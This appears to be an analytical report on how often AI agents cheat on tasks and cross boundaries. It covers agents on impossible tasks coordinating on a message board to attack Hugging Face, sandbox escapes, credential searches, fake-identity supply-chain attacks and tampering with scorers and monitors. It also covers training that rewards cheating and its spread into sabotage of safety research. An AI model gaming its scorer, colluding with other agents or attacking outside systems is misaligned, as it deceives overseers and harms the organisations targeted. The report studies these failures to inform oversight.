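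The Hugging Face incident provides similar evidence on a much larger scale. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the benchmark but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. METR also found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks.

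Some of this difference in cheating probably arises because agents with impossible tasks run for longer. An agent that solves its task submits the answer and stops, while one with an impossible task keeps running and has more time to come across the board. Giving both kinds of agent the same number of steps would show how much of the difference remains.

Nobody knows exactly how many ExploitGym tasks are impossible. The tasks require an agent to take control of a program by exploiting a flaw, but some of the flaws may only let it crash the program. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports that the benchmark's creators told its writer that 60 to 70 percent of the tasks can be solved in the standard set-up, which leaves 30 to 40 percent that cannot.

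This estimate is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's count. If 30 to 40 percent of 898 tasks were impossible, about 270 to 360 should have gone unsolved, but OpenAI counted only 198. The creators may have overestimated, or some of the correct answers OpenAI counted may have come from cheating. The two figures may also refer to different versions of the benchmark, since *Brief notes* says the benchmark has 869 tasks. Some of the 198 could be possible but too hard for every model so far, which would put the true number of impossible tasks below 198.

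The difference between an impossible task and a very hard one matters less to an agent than to the people designing the test. An agent can conclude that a task is impossible only from repeated failure. If every method it knows fails on a task that is possible, it may reach the same conclusion and have the same reason to cheat. Developers can remove or repair impossible tasks, but if they removed every task that is too hard for a model, they could no longer measure what it can't yet do.

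### Bigger budgets and more agents

OpenAI gave its agents a range of reasoning budgets, which limit how much text an agent can generate while working. Some were far larger than customers can use. OpenAI found that agents with larger budgets were more likely to probe their sandbox and eventually take part in the message board. Because OpenAI set the budgets in advance, they couldn't depend on how a run was going. This makes the result better evidence about length than a comparison of short and long runs, since a run can become long because it is going badly.

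It still doesn't show that agents become more willing to cheat as they work. A larger budget gives an agent more chances to find the board, just as more steps produce more events in the constant-chance model. It also gives an agent time to finish its honest attempts and try something else. OpenAI reported the effects of budget and of unsolved tasks separately. If a larger budget made little difference on solvable tasks but a big difference on unsolved ones, that would support the idea that agents turn to cheating once honest methods run out.

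The number of agents mattered as well. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000, the roughly 1,200 that used the board made up 6 percent, and the roughly 700 that joined the attack made up 3.5 percent. If OpenAI had spread the agents evenly across the benchmark, about 4,400 would have had one of the never-solved tasks. Most of those agents would then never have reached the board, perhaps because they ran out of budget or gave up.

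The constant-chance model assumes that each agent acts alone, so the expected number of events grows in proportion to the number of agents. The July agents shared what they found, so hundreds of them could use a discovery that an isolated agent had only a one in 10,000 chance of making. Doubling the number of agents would double both the expected number of discoveries and the number of agents able to use each one, so the total harm could more than double.

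The same sharing makes it misleading to count the 700 attackers as 700 separate decisions to attack a company, because many joined an operation that others had already started. A fair estimate of how often an agent would start such an attack by itself would have to rely on the agents that had no contact with the board.

### Which causes each study can separate

Longer tasks are usually also harder, more likely to be impossible, and worked on by more agents, and no study varies all four factors independently. The table shows what each source of evidence can contribute.

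| Evidence | What differed | What it can separate | What remains mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Size of the program | Excludes impossibility, since every task has a working solution | Size, difficulty and how thoroughly the visible tests cover the program |
| Thaman's chains | Number of linked tasks | Excludes impossibility | Length and the agent's ability to check its own work |
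| Thaman's hard versions | Amount and complexity of honest work | Holds the available shortcuts fixed | Difficulty and number of steps |
| Desai and colleagues | Model and task, with every task long | Shows that agents cheat on hard tasks that are possible | Length and difficulty |
| Zheng and colleagues | Point in the run at which cheating began | Order of events within a run | Growing pressure and runs that end soon after a cheat |
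| *ImpossibleBench* | Model, on short tasks with no honest solution | Separates impossibility from long runs | Nothing about length, since the tasks are short |
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Task and reasoning budget, with many agents in contact | Links larger budgets to more use of the board | Impossibility, extreme difficulty, time and the influence of other agents |

The best-supported cause is that honest work becomes harder or less likely to succeed. Thaman's agents cheated more when honest work became more demanding, even though the shortcuts stayed the same. On small tasks with contradictory tests, some models cheated most of the time, and OpenAI's agents gathered around tasks that nobody had solved. Longer tasks probably add to the effect by giving agents time to run out of honest options and find dishonest ones. There is only weak evidence that length by itself affects agents that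 are making good progress.

### More test gaming, or more boundary crossing?

Most of these studies measured test gaming. Thaman's agents had no network connection, so they could not have reached an outside system however long or hard the task was. The gap that Zhao and colleagues measured is between two test scores, so it would not reveal a break-in. Rising rates in either study are consistent with agents that game tests increasingly often but never leave their sandbox.

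Desai and colleagues provide a more informative comparison, because 14 of their 20 tasks allowed internet access. Agents worked for hours, usually failed and often tried to cheat, but every cheating attempt the reviewers identified took place on the machine the agent was already using. Some agents tampered with the software that would test their work, which is more serious than memorising answers, but none was reported to have attacked an outside organisation.

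The runs that Zheng and colleagues selected were mostly similar. They describe the exploits as local, although on two of the 178 tasks where they found cheating, agents escaped the sandbox through the software that controlled it. At least one other agent downloaded hidden answers from a public website. These cases show that agents cross boundaries outside cybersecurity exercises, but the way the team chose its runs makes it impossible to say how often.

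The difference may be because most of these agents had shortcuts close at hand. An agent that can copy an answer or alter a test on its own machine has no need to break into another one. OpenAI's agents believed the scorer would reject the flags they had worked out, so they searched further away. If this explanation is right, blocking the nearby shortcuts without fixing the impossible tasks could lead some agents to look for shortcuts on other machines. The agents studied by Desai and colleagues would not have shown this effect, because their cheats were rejected only after they had submitted their work and could no longer try anything else.

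The type of task may be another reason, since programming agents may not identify attacking another company as a way to finish their work.

The spreadsheet case showed, however, that agents can also attack other systems during ordinary work when their task is blocked. OpenAI found that models in training probed and exploited their surroundings particularly often when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken. It did not publish separate rates for blocked and working tasks, so the size of the effect is unknown.

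## Does it grow with the capability of the model?

A more capable model could be more dangerous because it has a higher propensity, meaning it attempts forbidden actions more often, or a greater reach, meaning its attempts would succeed more often and do more damage. Measuring one doesn't reveal the other, so each needs its own evidence, such as counts of attempts for propensity and tests of hacking skill for reach.

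### How harm can rise while attempts fall

A simple formula combines the two. Reach supplies the second and third terms.

expected harm = propensity × chance of success × severity

Suppose an older model tries to break out in 1 percent of its runs, succeeds in 1 percent of those attempts and does 1 unit of harm when it succeeds. Its expected harm per run is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.0001 units. A newer model tries in only 0.1 percent of its runs but succeeds in half of those attempts and does 10 units of harm when it succeeds. Its expected harm per run is 0.001 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.005 units, which is 50 times the older model's.

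The newer model misbehaves a tenth as often as the older one but does 50 times as much harm. Its developer would have to cut its attempts to one run in 50,000 to bring the harm down to the older model's level.

### Evidence that stronger models try less often

Zhao and colleagues compared each model's gap between visible and hidden test scores with its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic and professional subjects. Models with higher MMLU scores had smaller gaps, though even the strongest still had one. Nearly all the models passed the visible tests, but the weaker ones scored lower than the stronger ones on the hidden tests.

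This is weak evidence about a model's propensity to cheat. The gap also includes ordinary failures, so a model that is better at programming will have a smaller gap even if its propensity to cheat is the same.

After its incidents, Anthropic tested for more serious behaviour with a simulated capture-the-flag exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. Mythos 5 also did unusually badly on Anthropic's related tests, so part of the drop may be a return to normal after one bad model.

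OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports larger declines. It compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI ran these tests without some of the safeguards in its products.

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hardest ExploitGym tasks, with a second flag planted outside the target | A substantial attack on the planted services | 55.4% | 0% |
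| Office work interrupted by a warning or an access error | Looking for a way around the restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Office work after a safety monitor has blocked a command | Retrying the command or bypassing the monitor | 5% | 0% |
| Workplace software with ambiguous instructions | An unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| 54,218 simulated coding tasks | An action to which a reasonable user would strongly object | 0.135% | 0.063% |

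Only the test with planted flags measures reward hacking directly, because taking a flag would let the agent score without solving its task. The other tests mostly measure whether the agent crosses boundaries. Astra solved 1.3 percent of the ExploitGym tasks honestly, so easy tasks don't explain why it didn't cheat. OpenAI penalises cheating during training but says it did not build training tasks to match this test. It also warns that two planted services are limited evidence of how Astra would treat other boundaries.

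The coding result is based on 73 flagged actions by Sol and 34 by Astra. This drop is larger than chance would usually produce, but it may partly reflect what OpenAI's monitor could detect. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Flags for credential searches, however, became more common, and stolen credentials were central to the attack on Hugging Face.

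The LessWrong essay *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* doubts that OpenAI could have corrected Sol's problems so quickly. Sol and Astra came out less than two months apart, and the essay considers it plausible that OpenAI trained them in similar ways. This is a reason for caution, but the essay infers Astra's behaviour from assumptions about its training, whereas OpenAI measured that behaviour.

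AISI's results are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. The institute simulated difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent, sometimes by creating fake identities to get malicious code into a software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more clearly, it attacked outside targets in two of 500 runs. AISI found that Astra carried out such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models.

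Astra therefore looks better than its predecessors on OpenAI's tests and worse on AISI's. One possible reason is that a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software that other people maintain, requires sustained planning. A more capable model may get further with such an attack even if it is no more willing to start one.

### Evidence that stronger models try more often

Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and the same initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning. Thaman found cheating in 0.6 percent of V3's attempts (95 percent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6) and 13.9 percent of R1-Zero's (10.0 to 18.5). R1-Zero cheated more often in all four kinds of work.

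DeepSeek changed the whole later stage of training between the two models, so Thaman does not attribute the entire difference to reinforcement learning. But the same pattern appears at other companies. OpenAI's GPT-4o cheated in 0.9 percent of attempts, while o3, which had much more reinforcement learning, cheated in 11.8 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cheated in 0.8 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 4.6 percent.

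Capability alone explains little of the difference in cheating between models. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 percent of Thaman's tasks and o3 completed 87.9 percent, yet Opus 4.5 never cheated on the standard versions. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and cheating is only about 0.26, so success accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in cheating. Newer models don't always cheat more, either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated in 3.9 percent of attempts and the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none.

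A cheating rate of zero can depend on how hard the test is. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both cheated occasionally on the harder versions of Thaman's tasks, although neither model's increase is statistically significant by itself. If developers give each new model harder work, cheating that had disappeared on the old tasks could return.

### Finding an opening and using it

Capability can also change how often a model has the chance to cheat. Suppose an older model finds a file of answers in 20 of 100 runs and uses it in 10. A newer model finds the file in 80 of 100 runs and uses it in 24. The cheating rate has risen from 10 to 24 percent, although the share of runs in which the model uses the file after finding it has fallen from 50 to 30 percent.

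*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded these two steps separately. The benchmark covers ten kinds of work, including mathematics, writing, programming and board games. Most tasks contained a planted clue that led to answers the agent was not supposed to use. For example, when an agent was asked to identify where a photograph was taken, the image's metadata gave the location of a file containing the coordinates. Noticing this clue did not count as cheating unless the agent then tried to read the file.

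The team compared two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with newer ones on four of the tasks. The older models found fewer clues and acted on a smaller share of those they found. This suggests the newer models were both better at finding ways to cheat and more willing to do it.

The change is less uniform in the separate results. The table gives cheating rates for two pairs of models from the same companies, across all the examples the team tested each model on.

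| Task | GPT-5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate a photograph | 95% | 85% | 0% | 100% |
| Write to a brief | 95% | 35% | 53% | 100% |
| Design a protein | 5% | 70% | 0% | 100% |
| Prepare documents for a client | 30% | 55% | 5% | 40% |
| Average | 56% | 61% | 14% | 85% |

Google's newer model cheated about six times as often as its older one. OpenAI's two models cheated at similar rates on average, though Astra cheated much less than the other on writing and much more on protein design. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend across the industry.

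Current models also differ widely. Across all ten kinds of work, Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall score of the nine agents tested, at 11.2 percent, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9 percent. GPT-6 Astra scored 47 percent and GPT-6 Sol, from the same company and generation, scored 72 percent. These scores don't estimate how often the models cheat in normal work, because the team planted the openings. On several tasks, the checker also accepted only the planted answer, so honest work could never pass. An agent that found no clue would look honest even if it would have used one.

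### AISI's comparison of five models

AISI's July 2026 study found no clear trend by capability in how often models tried to cheat on the institute's own capture-the-flag exercises. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. A language model read the record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. AISI refined this monitor against examples that people had identified, but it can still miss cases, so the reported rates are lower bounds.

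The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the figures from AISI's charts.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The cheating rate fell and then rose slightly over three successive OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, so its rate has a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences among the three could easily be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for Mythos Preview's lower rate.

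AISI concluded that training methods, including training meant to make models behave well, substantially affect how much models cheat. The data are consistent with this, since both Claude models cheated less than all three OpenAI models. But data on five closely spaced models from two companies can't rule out a slow trend that would show up over several years.

The rates also combine attempts of very different seriousness. Searching the internet for a published solution counts the same as attacking the machine running the test. The OpenAI models mostly searched the internet and attacked other systems, while the Claude models more often tried to get around their sandbox restrictions. The overall rate could therefore stay flat even if the attempts became more dangerous.

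### Why rates from different tests do not compare

GPT-6 Astra's rate was 0 percent on OpenAI's planted flags, 12 percent in AISI's simulation and 47 percent on CheatBench. These figures are compatible because the temptation and the definition of failure differ from test to test. For the same reason, we can't tell which company's model is safer by comparing Anthropic's figure of 30 percent for Opus 5 with OpenAI's 0 percent for Astra. A useful comparison requires the same tasks, instructions, software and scoring for every model.

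Small changes in the instructions can matter more than a new generation of models. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored almost the same on CheatBench, at 47 and 46 percent. When Phan and colleagues added a sentence telling the agents to solve the problem themselves and submit their own work, Astra's score fell to 4 percent and Claude Fable 5.1's fell to 16 percent, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's score rose from 75 to 80 percent.

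In a separate chess test, the team first prompted agents to show that they could beat the best chess programs, which no language model can do on its own. Astra consulted a forbidden chess program in 90 percent of games. When the team instead asked about playing "with other players" in the prompt, the rate fell to 15 percent.

*Every Model Cheats* (2026) tested 22 models from seven companies on some of the Cybench hacking challenges, with and without instructions against cheating. It warns that other evaluations may include such instructions by default, which would make the tested models look more honest than they are without them.

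The software around a model can also affect how often it cheats. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 42 percent of CheatBench runs with its developer's own software and in 97 percent with a general-purpose alternative, while Astra's rate hardly changed. A company that improves its software between releases could therefore report a lower cheating rate without changing the model.

Repairs to a benchmark can have the same effect. When Thaman restricted access to files and strengthened the checks, the average cheating rate fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, and the agents completed about as many tasks as before. Anyone who compared an old model's cheating rate on the original benchmark with a new model's rate on the repaired one would see an eightfold drop, even if both models were equally inclined to cheat.

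Models that recognise a test may behave differently than they would in real work. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in 9.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. If Astra behaved well because it suspected a test, its low rate of severe flags would not carry over to real work. When OpenAI removed the tasks on which either model had mentioned this suspicion, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags than Sol. This makes test recognition a less likely explanation for the difference but does not rule it out, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

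Apollo Research, which also tested Astra before its release, found signs of test awareness in about half of its runs at the highest reasoning setting. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. On CheatBench, though, agents that suspected their honesty was being tested cheated in 75 percent of runs, compared with 62 percent for other agents. The suspicious agents may simply have been the ones that had found the planted clue.

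### Reach has grown quickly

The evidence on reach is much more consistent. AISI measures it partly with simulated computer networks in which an agent must complete a long attack. The attack on one of these networks, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take human experts an estimated 20 hours. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete the whole attack, finishing in three of its ten attempts.

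According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same exercise in six of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the increase from three to six could be luck. But the later version also finished "Cooling Tower", an exercise no model had solved before, in three of ten. GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts.

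AISI also uses shorter tasks to estimate the longest task a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace it would grow almost sixfold in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. The estimate for the newest models is imprecise because they solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, only six of which would take an expert eight hours or more.

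The simulated networks were easier targets than most companies because they had no active defences and the agent began with access to the network. AISI therefore doesn't claim that a model that finishes the exercises could break into a well-defended organisation. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that agents can break into a real company, although hundreds of them worked on it together.

In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Sol succeeded in 27 percent of attempts on a set of long hacking scenarios, and Astra succeeded in 59 percent. Astra's ability to evade detection was almost the same as Sol's, at 52 percent compared with 51.

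### Which change is larger?

Astra's chance of success is about 2.2 times Sol's (59 ÷ 27), and its severe flags in simulated coding are about 0.47 times Sol's (34 ÷ 73). Multiplying these ratios, as in the formula for expected harm, gives 1.0. If a successful attack by either model did the same damage, expected harm would therefore be unchanged, because Astra's better behaviour would offset its greater skill.

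This is only an illustration, because the flags come from coding work and the success rates from assigned hacking exercises. The result also depends on how propensity is measured. Attempts to get around warnings fell from 64 to 19 percent, which would leave expected harm at about two-thirds of its earlier level. Using the planted flags would put it at zero. Using AISI's simulated attacks, which became more common, would more than double it.

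The calculation also leaves out severity, which none of these tests measures. A model that can complete a longer attack can usually reach more systems, so each success may do more damage. If the damage per success doubled between Sol and Astra, attempts would have to fall by more than three-quarters to keep expected harm constant. The drop on the planted flags would be large enough, but the drop in severe flags would not be.

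## Can rewarding small cheats in training lead to larger violations?

Thaman compared two DeepSeek models with the same initial training, and the one that then went through reinforcement learning cheated far more often. The comparison covered only small cheats on short tasks. OpenAI's training records suggest that rewarding small cheats can also make a model more likely to tamper with its scorer or break into other systems. In experiments, cheating consistently spreads to similar tasks, but the results conflict on whether it leads to worse conduct.

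### How an unnoticed cheat earns reward

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a scorer checks the result, and the training program adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used a common method in which the model makes several attempts at the same task. In its simplest form, each attempt earns

credit = score − average score of the group

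The program then makes every step of an attempt more likely if the attempt received positive credit, and less likely if it received negative credit.

Suppose a model attempts a hard task and an easy task eight times each. On each task, one attempt passes by cheating in a way the scorer does not detect.

| | Hard task | Easy task |
|---|---|---|
| Honest passes | 0 | 6 |
| Passes by cheating | 1 | 1 |
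| Failures | 7 | 1 |
| Average score | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Credit for the cheat | +0.875 | +0.125 |
| Credit for each failure | −0.125 | −0.875 |

The cheat earns seven times as much credit on the hard task because its score is compared with those of seven failed attempts. If the task is impossible, only cheats can earn positive credit. An agent that correctly reports that the task is broken scores 0 like any other failure, so training makes honest reports slightly less likely. Without the cheat, all eight attempts would score 0 and earn 0 credit, so the model would learn nothing from the task.

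If the scorer notices a cheat and fails the attempt, training discourages that cheat, so the cheats that grow more common are the ones the scorer misses. They can start out very rare. A cheat that a model tries once in 10,000 attempts will turn up about 100 times in a million attempts.

Training also assigns credit to the whole attempt. An agent might spend hours on honest work, refuse to give up, search the machine for weaknesses and finally exploit one. Training reinforces all of this behavior together because the score doesn't identify the wrong step. The model could learn one particular trick, a habit of searching its surroundings when stuck, or a general tendency to do whatever the scorer will accept. These lessons would have very different consequences outside training, and the formula can't show which one a model has learned.

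### What OpenAI found in its training runs

After the July intrusion, OpenAI used AI monitors to review the reasoning, actions and final outputs from millions of past attempts. Most of the cheating it found was simple copying, but some was more elaborate. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent could send inputs to the hidden library and see the outputs, but it found a flaw in this setup, gained access to the original and copied it exactly. The copy earned reward, and training reinforced the behaviour.

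The agent that took control of its practice machine to change the time on a post also earned reward. OpenAI calls such behaviour out-of-bounds probing, which includes searching for hidden files or scoring code, inspecting network settings and testing the limits of the available tools. This probing increased during a training run that contributed to the internal research model.

The task with the post was impossible as OpenAI had built it, but the agent with the library had a working interface and could have written the program honestly. Training therefore rewarded boundary crossing on both an impossible task and a solvable one. OpenAI tries to repair faulty tasks, but says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended.

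In rare cases during training, agents without OpenAI's collaboration tool exchanged information through shared systems, as they did on the package service in May. These exchanges often began with a reminder that one agent had written to itself. The overall frequency of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant over the training run that OpenAI examined, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

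OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes only that the reinforcement of complex cheating "may have contributed" to the model's use of similar techniques in July. The order of events fits this explanation, since the model earned reward for probing before it attacked Hugging Face. But the published charts omit much of the evidence needed to establish a cause. The chart of probing covers "some part of training" in one run, although more than one run contributed to the model. The chart of serious communication has an expanded vertical scale, so its slope can't be compared by eye with the flat line beside it. The accompanying text doesn't report the starting or final rates, or what share of the cheats earned reward.

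The rise could also have other causes. During training, a model may get better at using tools or work longer on each task, and either change could lead to more probing even if no cheat had earned reward. Retraining experiments like those METR has called for could separate these effects. Nobody outside the company has confirmed the findings, since METR's investigation did not cover training.

### Experiments on how cheating spreads

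Researchers have deliberately tested for escalation since at least 2024, when Denison and colleagues trained models on mild forms of gaming and gave them opportunities for progressively worse ones, ending with the chance to tamper with the reward itself. According to Ozer and colleagues, the models tampered with the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14 percent, and tried to hide it in seven. The experiment showed that training on small cheats could lead to tampering that nobody had directly taught, but that this was rare even in a setting built to encourage it.

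*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) trained models on examples of cheating instead of rewarding them for it. The models learned to imitate an assistant that gamed its score in toy conversations, many of them unrelated to computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models then cheated on unfamiliar tasks, including more realistic ones, and sometimes in more egregious ways. Some of the models also misbehaved in ways unrelated to a score.

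Researchers call that last effect emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues first described it in models trained to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to programming.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for the same effect under more realistic conditions. They first told a model about several ways to cheat, either in its instructions or through synthetic documents (invented articles and papers that resemble ordinary training text). They then used reinforcement learning to train it on vulnerable coding tasks from Anthropic's real training programme, where those cheats would work. The model learned to cheat and also began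 to cooperate with malicious actors, reason about harmful goals and sabotage safety research. Ozer and colleagues cite an attempted-sabotage rate of 12 percent in one test.

This is the strongest experimental evidence that small cheats can lead to larger violations, because the training rewarded the model for passing coding tests, not sabotage. However, Anthropic had given the model knowledge of the cheats, and outsiders could not examine the model or its training tasks. Three teams have since tried similar experiments on models that anyone can download.

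The first team, Golechha, Black and Bloom of AISI, got mixed results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained four models, all of which learned to cheat when the instructions described how. The rate of broader misconduct depended heavily on the test. In one test, a trading assistant could get its role expanded by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules. A small model, Olmo 7B, did this in 65 percent of trials after one training run and 39 percent after another that differed only in its random starting point. When asked direct questions about alignment, the same two versions gave misaligned answers only 5.5 and 7.5 percent of the time. A comparison model that had no opportunity to cheat also became slightly more prone to misconduct, so cheating may not account for all of the increase.

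Jose and Stastny found a more consistent effect in Meta's Llama 3.3, which they trained on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model's misconduct in unrelated scenarios rose in the runs where it learned to cheat, at about the time it learned, and did not rise in the other runs.

Yudelson and Ivanov found almost the opposite. They trained two larger models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a wide range of coding tasks without telling them about any cheats beforehand. Both learned to cheat and did so more often on unfamiliar tasks. But their scores on the six tests of broader misconduct from Anthropic's study stayed at about zero, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed before the training too.

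One of the unfamiliar tasks comes close to testing whether an agent will cross a boundary, because the agent could speed up a calculation by obtaining more processors than it was supposed to have. The agent cheated more on this task as training continued, but mainly by doing long calculations in advance, a form of test gaming that did not require extra processors.

The trained models were also less persistent than the July agents. They often tried the first exploit they came up with and then stopped, even when a little more searching would have turned up a better one. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a "toolkit" of cheats and a mild preference for using them, but not a strong drive to seek reward. The training slightly penalized long attempts, which may have discouraged the models from searching.

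It is unclear why the results differ so much. The models are probably not immune to emergent misalignment, because Yudelson and Ivanov produced it in both by training them on examples of bad conduct. Documents or instructions about reward hacking may teach a model to see separate tricks as a single, disreputable kind of behaviour, while a model that discovers the tricks by itself may never make that connection.

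Broad tests can also miss early changes. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on examples of reward hacking. The model showed no misalignment on their main measure, but an internal feature that they associate with a toxic persona became more active. They describe this as suggestive evidence that the feature might give early warning of misalignment.

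### Learning what the scorer wants

A model might learn something broader than a set of tricks without becoming malicious. It could learn to find out what its scorer rewards and do that, regardless of what the user or developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a model can use a memorised cheat without considering the scorer, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to score highest.

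Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, measured the tendency by making two copies of the same model. Using synthetic documents, they taught one copy that the scorer rewards a certain coding style and that the developer prefers the opposite. They taught the other copy the reverse. The measure is

scorer gap = rate of the style when the scorer favours it − rate when the developer favours it

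If the first copy uses the style in 80 percent of its programs and the second in 20 percent, the gap is 60 percentage points. A model that just has a general tendency to use the style would use it equally often in both copies, so its gap would be zero. A model that favors the developer would have a negative gap.

The team applied this to versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that had no safety training. The gap tended to grow during the run, while the model's responses to other authorities changed much less. The effect extended to honesty in a test where an agent promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then needed the tool to finish its task. The agent's belief about what the scorer rewarded affected whether it kept its promise much more in the later version than in the early one.

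Training a model to reward hack also increased the gap. For a GPT-OSS-120b model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat, the average gap on one coding style was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less for a Kimi K2.5 model that had not learned to cheat as thoroughly. Yudelson and Ivanov used the same two base models, and their trained versions may be the ones Højmark and colleagues tested. If so, a model can become much more responsive to its scorer and still show almost no broader misconduct.

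Reward-seeking could explain why the July agents spent days trying to learn how their scorer worked, even though many already had the correct flag. It would also make a developer's tests less reliable, because a model may behave well only where it expects a scorer to check. But the o3 results concern coding style and simulated dilemmas, so they don't show that a larger scorer gap makes a model more likely to attack an outside system.

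### Does it matter whether the cheat is allowed?

The main reply to the escalation argument is that what a model learns from a cheat depends on its instructions as well as the reward. Rewarding a cheat also teaches the model to disobey if its instructions forbid cheating, but if they permit it, the model is still doing as asked.

Inoculation prompting uses this difference. Researchers add text to the training instructions that presents cheating as acceptable, then remove that text after training. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that this ties the bad behaviour to a context the model won't meet in normal use, so what it did in training has less influence on what it does later.

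Jose and Stastny tested inoculation prompting in their coding experiment. In one prompt, they told the model that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models still learned to cheat, but they scored very similarly on broader misconduct to models that had never learned to cheat. Since the tasks and rewards had not changed, the difference came from the framing. In Anthropic's study, inoculation prompting was the most reliable of three methods that prevented emergent misalignment. The other two were stopping the cheating itself and adding safety training across a wide range of situations.

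The method can also keep the cheating from carrying over. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models learned to cheat on arithmetic puzzles in nearly 100 percent of attempts while their instructions contained an extra sentence pointing to the loophole. Without that sentence, the models almost stopped cheating.

Golechha and colleagues saw no clear benefit from inoculation prompts. They tried six versions of the instructions, including ones that permitted cheating and ones that forbade it, and the highest rates of misconduct on two tests came from runs with inoculation prompts. But they ran each version only once, using a small model whose misconduct had already varied widely between runs. Their evidence is weaker than that of Jose and Stastny, who did five runs per condition.

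The effect of framing depends on how it is delivered. Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before it learned to cheat, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a way to help developers find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. After it learned to cheat, however, its misconduct scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not read the documents. The documents didn't prevent the wider effect and seem to have made it worse. Developers therefore can't rely on what a model says about cheating to predict how learning to cheat will affect it.

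If permitting a rewarded cheat makes it less harmful, forbidding it might make it more harmful. Yudelson and Ivanov tested this by warning their models, partway through training, that cheating was a sign of a broken and misaligned model. Cheating fell briefly and then rose again, and the models never mentioned the warning in the transcripts the researchers read. No broader misconduct followed. The models had still learned to ignore an explicit prohibition when breaking it earned reward, and such agents will be harder to restrain with instructions alone.

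A drawback of inoculation prompting is that it accepts cheating during training and can speed it up. That may be tolerable when every cheat stays inside a coding test. But OpenAI's agents first got onto the internet without permission during training, and an instruction that permitted any route to a passing score could have encouraged them to do so sooner.

### What the July agents may have learned

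There are three main explanations for how training could have prepared OpenAI's agents for the July attack. They can all be partly true, but they predict different behaviour.

| What training taught | What this predicts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general disposition to cheat | Misconduct spreads to unfamiliar tasks, including ones that work properly | Anthropic's study; the copied library | Yudelson and Ivanov found limited spread outside coding |
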